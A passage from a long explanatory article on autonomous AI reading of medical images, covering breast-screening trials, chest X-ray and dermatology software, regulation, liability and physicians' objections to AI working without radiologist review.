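The AI strategy found more cancers overall, but its autonomous part missed 11 that two radiologists had found among the scans the AI cleared. In the remaining third of the scans, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard strategy had missed, and missed 13 that the standard strategy had found. Radiologists working with AI support therefore added a net 41 cancers, and subtracting the 11 leaves the overall gain of 30. Some of the 54 may have been found because a second pair of radiologists noticed different things, and the higher recall rate probably helped too. Even so, keeping two radiologists on the low-risk scans and using AI support for the others would have found 239 cancers,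 though without saving any time.

As in MASAI, the extra detection came from AI assistance, and dividing the cases saved labour. Saving labour is still a strong argument for dividing cases where radiologists are scarce, but it differs from the argument that doctors do worse when they see the AI's opinion.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, presents the loss more favourably. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the software against 54 missed without it, but leaves out 13 that radiologists using the software failed to recall. With those included, the comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

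The AI missed cancer in about 1 in 1,800 of the scans it cleared, nearly three times MASAI's rate with the same software. Much of the difference seems to come from digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis scans. Based on the reported reductions in workload, the AI missed about one cancer in every 1,000 tomosynthesis scans it cleared, but only about one in every 5,400 ordinary mammograms, close to MASAI's rate. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 11 cancers in total, but they suggest that a hospital should not assume a cut-off is equally safe for both kinds of scan.

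### What other kinds of study add

Radiologists in AITIC also read the scans that AI cleared, so the trial shows which cancers autonomous reading would miss. Because women whose cancer was found by either strategy could be treated, it cannot show what happens when those cancers go undetected. Only a trial that randomly assigns women to have their low-risk scans cleared by AI alone, and then counts interval cancers, could show that. England's EDITH trial is far larger than MASAI and will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), but it tests AI as the second reader beside a radiologist.

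Retrospective simulations are cheaper than trials. Researchers run the AI on old scans with known results and count how many cancers fall below a given cut-off. Moshina and colleagues did this with 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis scans. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Simulations are good for choosing a cut-off, but they cannot show how radiologists would behave once most of the healthy scans were removed from their worklist.

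Deployment records show how AI performs in ordinary clinics. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women, and the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher when radiologists used AI. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so the women screened with and without AI may have differed in ways the researchers could only partly correct for. The radiologists also read the scans themselves. If a clinic left its low-risk scans to AI alone, it would need audits or a cancer registry to find the cancers the AI missed.

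### ChestLink

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification to report normal chest X-rays by itself since 2022. The software checks each X-ray for a wide range of abnormalities. It issues a normal report if it is highly confident that there are none, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which images were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. Part of that gap may be due to minor findings that a radiologist saw but did not think worth mentioning.

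The software achieves this sensitivity by clearing few X-rays, including only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Accounts of the study differ on how much work this saves because some report the 120 as a share of the normal X-rays (28%) and others as a share of all the X-rays (7.8%).

Negative predictive value also depends heavily on how common disease is among the patients. In the Danish data, ChestLink would have cleared 130 X-rays, 10 of them abnormal, so its negative predictive value was about 92%. Its sensitivity was excellent, at 99.1%, but its negative predictive value was far below that of AI in breast screening because nearly three-quarters of the Danish patients had an abnormal X-ray, whereas fewer than one in 100 women at a screening clinic has cancer. Kottler's reasoning therefore favours autonomous reading more in screening than in hospitals, where more patients are sick.

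The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that the share of X-rays AI could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across products, largely because some studies used screening populations and others used patients who were likely to be ill. Average sensitivity was 97.8%. A department cannot assume that a vendor's figure for either measure will hold for its own patients.

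### Skin and eyes

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of suspicious skin lesions and can discharge patients whose lesions it classes as benign. NICE, which advises England's health service on new treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM in 2025 while hospitals gather more evidence. Like ChestLink, DERM takes over cases that a specialist would otherwise have seen.

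AEYE-DS checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and the FDA has cleared it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. A primary care clinic can take the photographs and send only patients with a positive result to an eye specialist. Many people with diabetes never have the recommended eye examination, so for them the alternative to the AI may be no examination. When that is so, a missed case matters less than it would if the AI replaced a specialist's examination.

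### What regulators allow

The FDA has accepted autonomous results for narrow tasks such as the eye test, but it has not cleared Transpara to read screening mammograms autonomously. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. US federal mammography rules have also long required a qualified physician to interpret the images, so FDA clearance for autonomous use might not be enough unless those rules change.

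In June 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software that November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a product faster review and more contact with the agency, but it does not authorise sales. The AI is also not reading scans autonomously if a radiologist has to check its draft against the scan.

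Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the German company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal screening mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. Vara also supplied the AI for the large German study, but radiologists still read the scans in that study, so its results do not show how safely the software works alone. Certification allows Vara to sell the software for this use, but a screening programme that follows the European recommendation of double reading would have to change its own rules before using it that way.

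### Would the results hold in the United States?

Most of this evidence comes from programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram, while in the United States one usually does. The savings in MASAI came from removing the second reading, so that Swedish radiologists using AI did about 1.15 readings per woman, down from 2.07. An American clinic already does about one, so the same procedure would slightly increase its work. The clinic could reduce reading only by letting AI clear some scans alone, which MASAI did not test.

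AITIC tested autonomous reading, and its results look somewhat better when the AI is compared with a single radiologist, as in American practice, instead of two. In 10 of the 11 cancer cases that the AI wrongly cleared (91%), only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, according to ScreenPoint Medical. A radiologist working alone would have found about half of those 10, plus the one that both had seen. Compared with single reading, the AI would therefore have lost about six cancers instead of 11.

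American screening also differs in that it relies on tomosynthesis, takes place every year and serves a diverse population, as Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*. Yearly screening gives a missed cancer less time to grow before the next scan. But tomosynthesis may make misses more likely, since most of the cancers that the AI wrongly cleared in Spain were on tomosynthesis scans.

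American radiologists also recall about one woman in ten, compared with one in 50 in MASAI. Using software to clear low-risk scans could spare many healthy American women unnecessary tests, but the benefit would be small in Sweden, where false alarms are already rare. MASAI cannot show whether the software would perform equally well across racial and ethnic groups in America, because Swedish clinics do not routinely record race or ethnicity.

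## Objections from radiologists and other physicians

Few critics have answered Rajpurkar and Topol by name. Koçak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, cite the editorial and agree that well-structured role separation may let radiologists and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. But they also call a radiologist's final supervision "an indispensable component of all AI-supported activities", which seems to rule out autonomous reading by AI. Elsewhere they allow software to filter out clear-cut cases if the ambiguous ones go to an expert. These two positions are consistent only if supervision can mean auditing the software instead of looking at every scan.

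Most other critics address the wider question of whether AI should work without doctors. Nina Kottler and Curtis Langlotz spoke to Orenstein for the same article as Rajpurkar in May 2025, before the editorial came out. Their objections, and those of later critics, mostly concern the case allocation model and its use of autonomous AI reading.

### Humans and AI make different mistakes

Kottler helps run clinical AI at Radiology Partners, which tested several AI models on thousands of varied scans. She told Orenstein that the AI found disease physicians had missed, and that physicians who understood the technology found disease the AI had missed. She concluded that the two together can be more accurate than either alone, though she gave no figures.

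Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20 of 100 tumours, with only 4 in common. Together they find 96. If the radiologist dismisses half of the 16 tumours that only the AI found, the final count is 88. That is better than the radiologist's 80 alone, but it is only half the possible gain, and the radiologist will also have accepted some of the AI's false alarms.

A hospital can avoid some of this loss by asking someone else to settle the disagreements. Koçak and Cuocolo describe a breast-screening study in which AI checked mammograms after two radiologists had read them. If both radiologists had cleared a mammogram but the AI flagged it, an arbitrator decided. The extra check found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. This arrangement uses Kottler's point and still separates the roles, because both radiologists finish before the AI's result arrives. It would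 also repair the main weakness of the doctor-first model, but it adds work instead of saving it.

Ordinary assistive AI sometimes improves readers' accuracy too. In a prostate MRI study that Koçak and Cuocolo also cite, 61 readers assessed 360 scans. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

### What patients would accept

Kottler also objects that patients "do not desire" care that AI performs autonomously. She offers no survey to support this, and what patients want probably depends on the alternative. Someone facing a six-week wait for a radiologist might well accept a result from software the next day.

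In screening, though, even a little reluctance to have a machine read mammograms could do real harm, because healthy people can stay at home. Autonomous reading in AITIC missed 11 cancers that radiologists had found. Standard screening there found one cancer for every 158 women, so the programme would lose as many diagnoses if about 1,700 women, or one in 18, stopped coming for this reason. AITIC could not measure this effect because radiologists also read every woman's scan.

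Topol's general answer to fears of impersonal medicine is that AI can take over clerical work and give doctors more time with patients. This argument is more convincing for family doctors than for radiologists, who seldom meet patients. A screening programme could instead let women ask for a human reading, which would cost little if few did.

### Teammates or separate roles?

In *Beyond autonomy*, Ulas Bagci (2026) argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors". He says autonomous systems do well on narrow tasks but cannot handle the context, unusual cases and value judgements of real care. Bagci is an AI researcher in Northwestern University's radiology department, not a physician, and he does not cite the editorial.

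His best evidence against dividing the work is a Stanford experiment with AI agents, programs that each handled one part of a diagnosis. The researchers combined the best agent for each part, and this team diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly. A team of weaker but better integrated agents reached 77.4%. Handing a case from an AI to a radiologist could cause similar problems, for example if an otherwise excellent summary omits the one detail that mattered. This concern applies more to the two sequential models than to case allocation, in which one reader usually handles a scan from start to finish. The experiment is also only an analogy, because it didn't include doctors.

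Some of Bagci's other evidence supports Rajpurkar and Topol. He cites a 2024 study in which skilled clinicians lost almost half their diagnostic accuracy with AI support, because they deferred to the AI when their own first answer had been right. That failure came from clinicians working with AI, not from AI working autonomously. His examples of good AI teammates include software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient and a system that prepares the material for meetings about cancer cases. In both, the AI and the doctors do separate jobs, so these are also examples of role separation, although Bagci presents them as teamwork.

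Bagci also accepts autonomous AI for "low-risk, high-volume classification tasks", and gives ChestLink's reporting of normal X-rays as an example. Langlotz would rather train doctors than separate them from AI, but he told Orenstein that AI with no human oversight may be the best choice in some screening settings, when a scan is "almost certainly normal". He still wants a radiologist to judge the AI's results when it is used to detect disease or sort urgent cases.

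Both men therefore accept the most cautious form of case allocation, which radiology's leaders once opposed. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the RSNA, whose journal published the editorial in 2025, asked the FDA to hold off on rules for autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal scans, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. The two groups saw too little evidence that such software would work across different hospitals and patients.

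### Who answers for a missed finding?

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". Seth replies in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that this would destroy the chain of accountability. When a radiologist signs a report, everyone knows who is responsible for it. If nobody has read the scan, the hospital, the treating doctor and the vendor can each blame the others, and vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses.

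Seth also writes that current AI systems are approved only to support decisions. This is too broad, because the FDA has cleared AEYE-DS, an autonomous eye test. Seth is a neuroradiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, so his employer would lose customers if hospitals replaced radiologists with AI.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make a deeper version of the argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They think a doctor who must answer for a decision weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Parsons has no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

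Parsons and Rodman are writing about treatment, however, and they grant that AI can match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. A decision about surgery depends on what the patient wants from life, unlike a finding of a collapsed lung on an X-ray. They also say that accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision". A radiologist who signs AI-written reports all day without time to check them would not meet that condition, so the objection applies to hurried supervision as well as to autonomous reading.

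Rajpurkar had already addressed liability in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, a 2023 paper with Saenz, Harned and colleagues on how some of it could move to the developers of autonomous systems. That may be difficult in court. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and found little case law and serious difficulties in holding developers liable under traditional rules. A hospital could still write the vendor's share of the liability into the purchase contract before it starts using the software.

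Assistive AI also has a liability problem. Koçak and Cuocolo note that responsibility stays with the radiologist or clinician as long as they make the final decision. The radiologist therefore carries the legal risk of deciding when to trust the AI, a judgement that radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made badly. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

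### Losing skills, or never gaining them

Radiologists learn to recognise disease by seeing thousands of normal and abnormal scans. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) worries that trainees will miss this education if AI does the hard parts of interpretation from the beginning. She calls the result "never-skilling". Koçak and Cuocolo point out that even a tool that only sorts the worklist can interfere with this learning, because a trainee who opens a scan at the top of the list already knows that the AI found something.

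The risk of losing skills differs between the workflows. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions a documented loss of skill among endoscopists who had used assistive AI during colonoscopies. Under case allocation, radiologists would read many of their scans without AI help, which should keep them in practice. However, they would lose the steady supply of normal scans, which matters most to trainees who are still learning what normal looks like.

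Wu's remedy is for trainees to interpret each image before they see the AI's assessment, which is close to the doctor-first order that Rajpurkar suggests for teaching residents. A department that uses autonomous reading could also give trainees a random sample of the scans that the AI has cleared. The sample would double as an audit, but a slow one, because at MASAI's rate trainees would have to read about 5,000 low-risk scans, on average, to find one missed cancer.

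### What doctors say in surveys

In a 2026 poll by Sermo, a company that surveys doctors online, no physician said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports on the company's survey of 116 US clinicians, who all responded within five hours on 30 July. They included nurse practitioners and physician assistants but no radiologists. Of the respondents, 99% agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

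Physicians were more divided when Sermo asked whether AI recommendations should ever go to patients without a physician's review. Forty-two percent would always require review, 49% would allow exceptions in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow unreviewed recommendations in most situations. A majority was therefore open to some unsupervised AI, and a mammogram that is almost certainly normal could plausibly count as low-risk.

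Surveys also show that many radiologists, but not all, want to stay in charge. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, which Koçak and Cuocolo cite, 45% said radiologists should retain full responsibility for AI outputs that influence clinical decisions. About 47% expected AI to increase their reporting workload.

Few doctors have much experience with diagnostic AI on which to base an opinion. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026, according to The ASCO Post, and EMARKETER reports that 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

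Radiologists also have to consider their workload and income. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* uses a model of radiologists' tasks to predict that they are unlikely to lose jobs to AI within five years, because the number of scans will keep growing. But it also predicts that tools that take over studies or draft reports will reduce the workload more than detection and triage tools will. Radiologists who fear for their income therefore have more reason to resist role separation than assistive AI.

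The AMA's official position leaves room for some kinds of role separation. In June 2026 it adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, which conflicts with autonomous reading. Its August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is more flexible. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology and advancing the profession. Its stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and physicians would help decide which work technology can safely support. Either sequential model could fit within this framework.

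### The criticism that role separation is too cautious

The same month, University of Pennsylvania bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argued against the AMA's position in *JAMA*. They wrote that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI, and that autonomous systems will probably be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. If they are right, hospitals that reserve difficult cases for doctors will eventually give those patients worse care.

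According to Medical Economics, they reason that large language models already rival or beat doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. When AI is better than humans at a task, adding a human makes the result worse, as the meta-analysis of 106 experiments found. They also argue that doctors distrust algorithms even after learning they are more accurate, and that relying on AI erodes the skills doctors need to supervise it.

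Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the better AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. A doctor who reviews 1,000 cases can correct up to 100 errors if the AI is right in 900 of them, but at most one if it is right in 999. With the more accurate AI, wrongly overruling it twice leaves patients worse off, even if the doctor also corrects the AI's one error.

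But this treats all errors as equal. In cancer screening, a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI may only cause an unnecessary follow-up test, while one who catches a tumour the AI missed could save a life. A few extra false alarms may be worth accepting for each additional cancer found.

The article's evidence comes mostly from simulations and written cases. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. One exception is a trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, but adjusting insulin is a narrow task. The article also cites a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, but this doesn't show that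 the doctors made the AI's results worse.

Emanuel and his co-authors, who otherwise advocate autonomous AI, make an exception for radiology. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they think AI and doctors still work best together there, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Rajpurkar and Topol, by contrast, want less of that collaboration in radiology.

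Three of the four co-authors have a financial stake in AI or healthcare companies. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile response in The Medical Republic, points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings.

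John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, defended doctors in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) by saying that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. That defence is awkward for radiologists, who spend much of their day interpreting tests.

Topol rejected the article's conclusion too. According to Southwick, he commented on X that the studies did not reflect real-world medicine and that the case "remains unproven". The same complaint applies to some of the evidence in his own op-ed, including the chest X-ray experiment.

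In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and says that a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding it back. The FDA has begun to consider regulation. Owens reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians are assessed. This approach resembles the certification pathway that Rajpurkar and Topol proposed.
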